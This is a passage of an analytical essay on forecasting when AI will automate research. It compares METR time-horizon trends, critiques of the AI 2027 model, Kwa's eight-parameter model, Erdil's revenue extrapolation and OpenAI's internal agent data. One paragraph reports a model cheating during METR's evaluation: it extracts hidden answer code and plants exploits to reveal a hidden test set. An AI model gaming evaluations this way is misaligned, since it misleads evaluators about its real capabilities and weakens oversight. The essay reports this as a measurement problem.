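The trend in METR's time horizon is the easiest case. The earlier example went from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours in seven four-month doublings, or 28 months. The formula uses only three numbers (the start, the threshold and the doubling time), but the forecaster must also choose a success rate and the shape of the curve. Each row of the table changes only one of these five choices.

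| Choice changed | Months from March 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | July 2028 |
| Doubling time of 197 days (models since 2019) | 45 | December 2029 |
| Doubling time of 131 days (models since 2023) | 30 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 89 days (models since 2024) | 20 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of one working month (167 hours) | 14 | May 2027 |
| Threshold of 130 working years | 56 | November 2030 |
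| Start at 8.5 hours | 32 | November 2028 |
| Start at 55 hours | 21 | December 2027 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 36 | March 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 21 | December 2027 |
| Each doubling 10% longer than the last | 38 | May 2029 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by almost three months. The start and the threshold are inside a logarithm, so a 10% error in either moves it by only a little over two weeks. But nobody knows the threshold to within 10%. The highest threshold in the table, which is roughly Eli Lifland's estimate for the Automated Coder, is more than 1,500 times the lowest. This disagreement would remain even if METR measured every model's horizon perfectly.

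### What goes into the measured numbers

All three doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the original measurements. They differ only in how far back the fitted line starts. A forecaster who uses 89 days assumes that the faster growth since 2024 will last, and one who uses 197 days assumes that growth will fall back to its long-run pace. There are too few models to tell which assumption is right. For models since 2023, the confidence interval on the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which by itself allows forecasts from two years to just over three.

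The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used to test the models. For the revision, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend became steeper because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days, which would put the working-year threshold 38 months away instead of 30, even though the models were mostly the same. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier and listed the switch to the new measurements first among its reasons.

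The starting values of 8.5 and 55 hours are the ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The interval is wide partly because the test set has few tasks that the best models fail. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too long, the newest models' horizons are too long as well, while older models' horizons, which depend on short tasks, are about right. The trend would then start too high and rise too steeply.

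Cheating makes the starting value even harder to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set. An evaluator can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on this choice. If the horizon doubles every four months, each factor of two that this choice adds to the starting value brings the forecast date four months closer.

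For the success rate, the table assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This was about right in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of roughly an hour. A factor of four is two doublings, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date eight months later. METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the doubling time needn't change.

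An employer might want a 99% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the fitted success curve implies a 99% horizon about a hundredth of the 50% horizon, which moves the forecast more than two years later, to the autumn of 2030. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The delay therefore depends on the curve's formula, which nobody has tested properly at success rates that high.

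Newer figures lead to the same date as the base example, July 2028, but only because a shorter doubling time makes up for a lower starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that, in METR's November update, the best models manage tasks of about a working week and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 would then take 20 months from November 2026. In the base example, doubling every four months from 16 hours would have given 64 hours by November, not 40. This shortfall doesn't show that growth slowed, because the 16-hour estimate was so uncertain and METR has since added longer tasks.

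### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The shape of the curve can matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose the first doubling takes a time $T_0$ and each later one takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the one before. After $n$ doublings the time elapsed is

$$t_n = T_0 \, \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, $r$ is 0.9 and the denominator is 0.1. As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $10\,T_0$, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. This is why the horizon became infinite after 40 months in the earlier example, where the first doubling took four months.

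The choice of threshold matters much less on this curve. The curve reaches one working year in 21 months and 130 working years in 31 months, a difference of ten months, compared with 28 months on the plain exponential. The forecast depends more on $r$. Reaching 130 working years takes 41 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 24 months if each is 15% shorter.

Past data gives only limited help in choosing the shape of the curve. METR's original 2025 paper compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. That counts against the hyperbola, but endless other curves also reach infinity at a finite date, and a curve that bends gently can look straight for a long time. METR also decided against a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. Fitting one to the early part alone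 would have made the estimated ceiling very sensitive to small changes in the data.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 had as one of its main parts a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of their two methods, they extended METR's 80% horizon, starting at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave the shortening curve and the plain exponential about equal weight, with a small remainder for growth that slows down. They then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

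In June 2025, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Three of his objections to the shortening curve and the research speed-up concern assumptions that a list of parameters would hardly reveal.

#### The starting point barely matters

The forecasters disagreed about the threshold by a factor of 80. Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half would be enough for a superhuman coder, and Lifland thought the horizon would have to be ten years. On the exponential curve, the horizon reaches their two thresholds more than two years apart. On the curve with shortening doubling times, it reaches Jurkovic's after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, before any research speed-up.

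Changing the starting horizon also left the most likely date the same. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, but on the shortening curve they all fit in before the limit of 45 months, so Lifland's threshold arrives only eight months later. On the exponential, it would arrive 13 years later.

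titotal thought a curve with this property needed strong evidence behind it. The forecasters answered that nobody should lower the starting horizon and leave the first doubling time alone. In their view, how easy the next doubling is depends on what the AI can already do, whatever the calendar date. An AI with a tiny horizon would be at a much earlier point on the same curve, where doublings are slow. By this rule, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

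That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which describes a world the model was never meant to cover. But the horizon lengths METR measures still have little effect on the forecast date. If METR found that all its human times were too long by half, every horizon would fall, but the observed doubling time would stay the same and the shortening curve would give nearly the same date. Most of the date comes from the first doubling time and the 10%. The forecasters chose the 10% by judgement and at first gave it no uncertainty.

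#### Reasons for the curve

One of the forecasters' reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training finished, and Grok 3 after one month. titotal pointed out that this is instead a reason to expect longer doublings. If the delay has been shrinking, release dates have been closer together than training dates, which makes the recent trend look steeper than it was. The forecasters agreed and dropped the argument.

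They also thought that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53, which matches the curve. They reasoned that long projects repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend on many separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that gets better at planning should therefore improve on all long tasks together. They had no measurements to support this, and neither did titotal, who doubted it for language models because they learn from examples, and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

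By the end of 2025 the forecasters relied more on the argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If AI gets there with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They had mentioned this argument in their original write-up but doubted it, because success rates fall as tasks get longer, even for people, so the horizon might stay finite. titotal rejected it because an infinite horizon would mean a task that would take a person infinite time. The forecasters answered that it means only that the AI can do every task people can do, however long. Lifland addressed the falling success rates by considering repeated attempts. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of completing some enormous task, and an AI is that person sped up a hundredfold. If the AI can make a hundred independent attempts and recognise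 a success, it succeeds about 87% of the time, above the 80% threshold.

This is plausible, though attempts at the same task by the same system are rarely independent. Even if Lifland is right about the endpoint, the argument doesn't establish when the curve bends or why the shortening should be 10%. To check the curve, he estimated from his own experience of coding how hard various doublings would be, before he knew what his answers implied. He expected the shortening to become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. By that standard, the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because no equally simple curve fitted his estimates better, but changed the typical shortening from 10% to 8%. He also said he should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight.

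#### Running the model backwards

The third objection concerned the research speed-up. In the model, AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.1 in early 2025, and this factor rose smoothly to a much higher value by the time the superhuman coder arrived. The equation didn't treat 2025 as a special starting point, so titotal ran it backwards. It gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research then, and it implied that progress had become about 66% faster in three years. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up the algorithmic side of progress by 3% to 30%.

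The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the *gain* from AI, which is the factor minus 1, but the code interpolated the factor itself. With Lifland's final value of 8.5, the two versions differ a lot halfway through:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later. It also made the shortening curve fit past horizons better, which the forecasters admitted was partly luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

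They still disagreed that the model was bad. A 30% chance is enough to justify preparing for an early date, and in their view the alternative to an imperfect model was intuition alone. That seems a fair defence of publishing the model, but it's a weak defence of the original date, because corrections of more than two years are large for a date that was only about two and a half years away.

Forecasters had to guess the speed-up in 2025, but they now have some measurement of it. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the change. Simply halving the 28 months in the base example could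 count part of the acceleration twice, because the four-month doubling time comes from recent models and may already include some of it.

### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, published a structural model with far fewer inputs than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. He had found the AI Futures Model extremely sensitive to the factor by which each doubling of the horizon becomes easier or harder than the last. This is the same quantity as $r$ above, but measured in effective compute instead of months. Changing it alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too loosely defined for anyone to estimate this factor precisely, so he left horizons out of the model in his note for METR.

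The model has two equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

$S$ is the efficiency of AI software and $S'$ its rate of increase. $L$ is human research labour, $C$ is computing power, and $f$ is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when $f$ reaches 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and extra computing help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly software gets harder to improve, as in Davidson's model. In the second equation, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $CS$ is effective compute, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how steeply automation rises.

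Kwa made three choices that he expected to delay the forecast date. First, the fraction $f$ can approach 100% but never reach it, whereas the AI Futures Model allows the full automation of coding. Second, extra work on one task can't make up at all for missing work on another, so automating 90% of tasks multiplies effective labour by ten, compared with 32 for coding labour in the AI Futures Model. Third, the model doesn't include doublings that keep getting shorter. He was less cautious in letting unlimited computing power produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers.

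His inputs were what he called educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. He assumed that in January 2026 software was becoming five times as efficient each year and AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks. He also assumed that going from 50% automation to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With these ranges he got the median of late 2032 given earlier for over 99% automation, though later in the note he gives it as mid-2032.

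#### What sets the date

A rough calculation shows where 2032 comes from. On this S-shaped curve, the log-odds of the automated fraction $f$, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% raises it by 5.1, which takes about two million times as much effective compute at the middle value for the steepness. Kwa assumed that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Combined with the fivefold yearly gain in software, that makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, which gives a date of September 2031. The full model gives a date about a year later because growth in computing power slows after 2029 and software gets harder to improve.

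The model behaves much like an extrapolated trend in effective compute, plus a curve that converts compute into automation. AI's help speeds up research only modestly. For Kwa's range of $\alpha$, a tenfold increase in effective labour makes research between 1.25 and 2.2 times as fast. One reader removed software progress from the model, so that only computing power grew, and still got 99% automation by 2045.

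The same calculation shows which inputs matter:

| Input changed in the rough calculation | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI can do in January 2026 (25% or 50%) | May 2032 | February 2031 |
| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation (4.5-fold or 67-fold) | January 2029 | May 2034 |
| Share of automation that counts as the milestone (95% or 99.9%) | November 2029 | April 2034 |

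Halving or doubling today's automated share moves the date by little more than a year. Changing the steepness of the curve moves it by more than five years, which agrees with the sensitivity analysis in METR's note, where the steepness and $\beta$ had the largest effects and the other parameters had modest ones. The milestone in the last row, which Kwa set at 99%, isn't one of the eight parameters. Lowering it to 95% moves the date almost two years earlier.

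Kwa hoped that measurements of uplift would constrain the steepness of the curve better than horizons could. In the discussion of his note, he gave the example that if AI could do at most 20% of research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the log-odds rose by almost 0.9 in a year, and a curve that steep makes very late dates unlikely. Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about uplift to rely on such figures. After discussing it, they agreed that uplift might become the better input by the end of 2026, though they may have disagreed about how likely that was.

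After varying his model, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That confidence comes from the narrow ranges he gave the parameters and the assumption that the S-shaped curve holds all the way up, not from the small number of parameters. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. The model is also hard to test against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

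### What a count of parameters leaves out

By the usual count of parameters, the methods need very different numbers of assumptions. The trend line and the simple uplift model each need three, Kwa's model needs eight, and the AI Futures Model needs 33. titotal counted nine in the simpler *AI 2027* method and about five more in the other one. METR's trend in early 2025 rested on data from only 11 AI models. A model with more parameters than data points can fit nearly any history, so titotal preferred a plain exponential.

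Forecasts with few assumptions can be unreliable too. titotal fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They fit the existing data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving a reason to ignore some of the points. Their dates for reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold ranged from 2026 to never, with 2029, 2031 and 2035 in between. The two steepest curves have turned out too steep, but the data from early 2025 couldn't have ruled them out.

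A number the forecaster fixes is still an assumption. METR's straight line and the *AI 2027* curve both assume how much shorter each doubling is than the last, 0% for the line and 10% for the curve, but only the curve's list of inputs includes this figure. Two of Kwa's eight parameters are entire projections, one for computing power and one for the research workforce. The projection for computing power alone assumes growth of 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then a slowdown from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. If investors lost interest in 2028, both projections would be wrong at once, and varying the other six parameters wouldn't reveal the error.

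Sensitivity tests can miss an assumption in the same way. The second *AI 2027* method began by estimating when AI would score 1.5 on a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, which was Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate for the best human experts. They fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 in either direction changed the date by only about half a year, so they concluded that the ceiling didn't matter much. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and titotal noted that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve never reaches 1.5. Lifland and Jurkovic had good grounds for a high ceiling, because solutions scoring 1.0 already existed and they had reason to think much higher scores were possible, but those grounds came from outside the test. Each forecaster then entered his own date into the simulation, informed by the fit, rather than using the fitted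 date directly. The original write-up hadn't made this clear.

Forecasters who favor a longer list of assumptions argue that a cause left out of a model can still affect the arrival date. If AI is going to speed up research, a forecaster with no parameter for this must either assume the effect is zero or adjust the final date by intuition, which other people can't inspect. This is a sound argument for including the causes that matter, but not for adding ones that barely move the date, since those make a model harder to check and its bugs easier to miss.

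A better test than counting assumptions is how far the date moves when each input, including the fixed ones, varies across its defensible values. In the table for the trend line, the threshold moves the date by 42 months, the doubling time by 25, the shape of the curve by 17, the starting horizon by 11 and the success rate by 8. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a spread of about 53 months. Agreeing on the threshold would reduce that spread by almost 40%, while measuring the starting horizon perfectly would reduce it by only 2%.

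## Whether benchmark trends describe real work

Forecasters disagree about the threshold partly because the work they measure differs from the work they care about. A time horizon of one working year on METR's tasks means that an AI could do a year of an engineer's job only if success on those tasks carries over to the job. For years forecasters had to assume that it did, or guess at a correction. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) do the work of the companies' own researchers, so people can begin to check that assumption.

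### Extrapolating revenue instead

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought benchmarks were the wrong thing to extrapolate. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) wanted to estimate when AI would fully automate remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. No benchmark measures the ability to do all those jobs. Labour's share of the American economy does reflect it, but extending that trend gives a date a century or more away. He chose to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most AI developers their chips and publishes its accounts every quarter.

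He based his threshold on the roughly $7.4 trillion a year that Americans earn in jobs that can be done remotely. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion for the world, then lowered that to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.

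Erdil expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year during the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, with the annual rate rising by about $20 billion each quarter. He thought linear growth was too pessimistic an assumption, since it would take centuries to reach that point, so he assumed a growth rate that falls by about 30% with each doubling. His median estimate for the automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

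So far the exponential has predicted Nvidia's revenue better than the straight line. Fortune reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to late July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier. That is $385 billion a year, and this annual rate had risen by about $50 billion a quarter instead of $20 billion. If revenue keeps growing by 106% a year, the annual rate would double another 5.7 times and reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032.

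This doesn't refute Erdil, because his slowdown mostly affects later doublings. But his date depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. If it began in mid-2025 with a doubling that took one year, and each later doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, revenue reaches the threshold in about 2049. If it begins only now, after one more year of growth at the old pace, the same rule gives 2042.

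Erdil's second argument for his 20-year estimate resembles Moravec's calculation but uses all human brains instead of one. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to four million people at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain. At current price trends, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, around ten times the total for all human brains.

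Erdil argues that computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks get closer to what human brains evolved to do. He is answering the objection that computers usually become far cheaper than people at a task soon after they can first do it. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does.

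People who forecast early dates mostly expect AI to automate AI research first, but Erdil thought this was unlikely to speed up progress rapidly. He gave a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in chips. He expected shortages of computing power and data to hold research back. He also thought a researcher's job is full of messy details that coding tests leave out, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. The internal data from OpenAI and Google are most relevant to this last claim.

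### What METR's tasks leave out

METR scored each of its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts points out that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend looked much the same for the messier and the cleaner tasks, which is some reassurance that messiness doesn't change it, but the tasks cover only the lower half of the scale.

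METR designed the instructions in HCAST, one of its task sets, to be unambiguous and to need little background. A program scores the result, and the AI never has to deal with another person. By contrast, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes workplaces where tasks depend on one another, goals shift as the work goes on, and colleagues sometimes can't agree afterwards whether somebody did the job well.

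In 2025, AI tools slowed developers down in a randomised trial that included many hour-long tasks, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Automatic scoring of benchmark tasks may explain the discrepancy. METR (2025) suggested that AI is better at work a program can check, and that people often give it work that no program can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing which to pursue.

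The human completion times used to measure AI are another source of error. According to METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the people it timed knew the field but had no context for the particular task. An employee who already knows the code might need far less time. If a task takes a newcomer an hour and that employee six minutes, an AI with a one-hour horizon on METR's scale has a six-minute horizon on a scale based on the employee's times.

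### What OpenAI and Google measured

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used benchmarks and internal company data to estimate the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. From the internal data, he estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the benchmark-based estimates, he used a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capability index. These came to roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer.

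The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Later models are presumably better, so the current multiple is probably higher than 15, but a multiple of 33 assumes that the five-point rule continues to hold.

Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes no such adjustment for Google, so the difference between 16 and 9 minutes isn't good evidence that Google's agents are worse. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

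OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company scored its researchers' requests from January to July. An AI classifier reviewed the sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed, and assessed whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Its "researchers" included people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

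These choices make a comparison with METR rough. METR timed people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI relied on an AI's estimate, and if that estimate is twice the true time, the internal horizon is twice as long as it should be. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also tidier than the ones OpenAI excluded, which would make the agents look more capable. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person also stepped in to help the agent at least once.

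The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used a revised method and reported tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

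A single horizon averages over these differences. A company that could automate monitoring but not infrastructure would still need its engineers, and when it stopped needing them would depend on the kind of work that was slowest to be automated rather than on the average.

### A fixed gap or a widening one

Naam's comparison affects an arrival date in one of two ways, depending on whether the gap is stable. Let $G_0$ be the gap today, $d_b$ the doubling time of the benchmark horizon and $d_r$ that of the horizon on real work. After $t$ months the gap is

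$$G(t) = G_0 \cdot 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{d_b} - \frac{1}{d_r}\right)}$$

If the two doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the gap stays at a factor of 33. That is five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the real-work horizon runs 20 months behind the benchmark one. The benchmark horizon would grow from nine hours in October 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours by May 2029. The real-work horizon, starting from 16 minutes, would reach that length in January 2031. Even the hundredfold gap that Naam finds between real work and the original *AI 2027* scenario would mean a lag of only 27 months.

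If AI performance improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay in reaching a threshold grows with the distance to it. With a doubling time of eight months instead of four, the gap between real-work and benchmark performance doubles every eight months, and agents reach the working-year threshold in 2035. A forecaster who believes this would need to change the benchmark trend's slope as well as shift it.

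Naam thinks the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. One can assume typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks, fit METR's success curve to each month's rates, and read off both horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
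|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the capability index. At five points per doubling, the benchmark-based horizon doubles every 3.7 months. Over seven months, the gap between that horizon and the horizon on real work therefore grew by a factor of only about 1.4 at 50% success, but nearly tripled at 80%. If the 80% horizon on real work kept doubling every 19 months, it would not reach a working year until about 2047.

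The 80% row supports Naam, but it's fragile. No published rate in the calculation is near 80%, so the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Had agents succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. (That the table agrees with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's results and this calculation doesn't.)

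Impossible requests matter even more. If a tenth of all requests had no solution, no agent could score above 90%, and an 80% success rate would mean 89% of the solvable tasks. Removing that tenth from both months' requests shortens the doubling time at 80% success from 19 months to 9. At 50% success it falls to 4.4 months, close to the benchmark's pace. Much of the apparent stagnation at high success rates could therefore come from failures that better models can't remove. An employer who wants reliable work would still face those failures, unless people learn to write clearer requests or agents learn to ask what the user meant.

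OpenAI's series therefore suggests that the gap is nearly fixed for work that somebody can check and repeat, but it does not rule out a widening gap for work that has to be right the first time. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, seven months of data are far too few to support a forecast for 2031 for either kind of work.

### Did the forecasters already allow for it?

Part of the gap was expected. METR knew that an expert in a particular area often works much faster than the people it timed, perhaps up to ten times faster, and the *AI 2027* forecasters warned that real tasks might differ from METR's. Naam acknowledges both points. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or about seven months of progress. But that correction applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an expert would take. If it estimated a newcomer's time, the scales already match and the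 whole 33-fold gap is a difference in ability.

Some thresholds already allow for real work being messier than METR's tasks. Eli Lifland's threshold of about 130 working years can be defended partly as a correction for this. Dividing it by 33 gives four years of real work. Adding 20 months to his date because of Naam's comparison would therefore partly count the same problem twice. This objection doesn't apply to someone whose threshold is one working year on METR's scale, with no allowance for messiness. Neither forecaster has allowed for the gap between METR's tasks and real work continuing to grow.

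METR is also trying to improve the measurements. When it enlarged its task set in January, it expected to make further changes to its evaluations (METR, 2026). Naam credits it with a new report on the problem, published the same day as his post.

### Choosing what to delegate

Internal data have a weakness that benchmarks don't, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agent. OpenAI warned that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This effect could be large. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks has an overall success rate of 52% if it gets equal numbers of each. If three quarters of its tasks are monitoring, the rate is 65.5% without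 any improvement in the agent.

There is some evidence that the mix of tasks changed. Monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But researchers were also giving agents longer and higher-level work, and if they posed vaguer problems as their trust in the agents grew, the success rates would understate the improvement. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this bias, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

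The same researchers find agents far more useful than a 16-minute horizon suggests. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In October the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. An agent that fails often can still save time if its failures are easy to spot and a second attempt takes little effort. This is one reason to forecast from coding uplift, which doesn't depend on whether agents can finish long tasks unaided. However, high usage alone doesn't prove that research is going faster.

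A company could check whether its agents have improved or are just being given more suitable tasks by drawing requests at random from its researchers' whole workload and giving them to both people and agents. Chan and colleagues propose such randomised comparisons, among other measures, to track the automation of AI research, but warn that they would take considerably more effort than staff surveys or standard evaluations.

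## How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody can rerun the past with a different forecasting method, so we can test a method only by comparing old forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of inputs, such as computing power, and forecasts of when AI will arrive need separate scores, because a forecaster can predict computing power correctly and still get the date wrong, or get the date right only because two errors cancelled out.

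### Good hardware forecasts, bad AI dates

Moravec's hardware forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer, ran at about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2002, passing his threshold of 10¹³ about eight years earlier than he had forecast in 1988. He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by 2030, and this also happened early. Kurzweil's mid-2020s figure of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar means that $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is more than either of Moravec's later estimates for the brain.

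Human-level AI did not arrive with the supercomputer, so if Moravec meant that it would, he was wrong by at least sixteen years. His forecast could still prove right if he meant 2030–2040, the dates in his 1991 paper. But in that paper he also expected robots with roughly a reptile's competence by 2010, and none were on sale by then.

Moravec's neglect of training computation is enough to explain why his forecast failed. He extrapolated the right trend, but his threshold included only the computation needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to train one. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, which would have taken a machine running at 10¹³ operations a second more than 300 years.

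Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023, but his own later figure is lower by a factor of 74. At one doubling every 19 months, the rate over his whole series, closing that gap would take ten years. His date for the Turing test, 2029, hasn't come yet, and whether language models have already passed depends on how long the judges get and how hard they try. He could well be right about 2029 even though his hardware forecast was ten years off, because AI companies spend far more than $1,000 on a computer.

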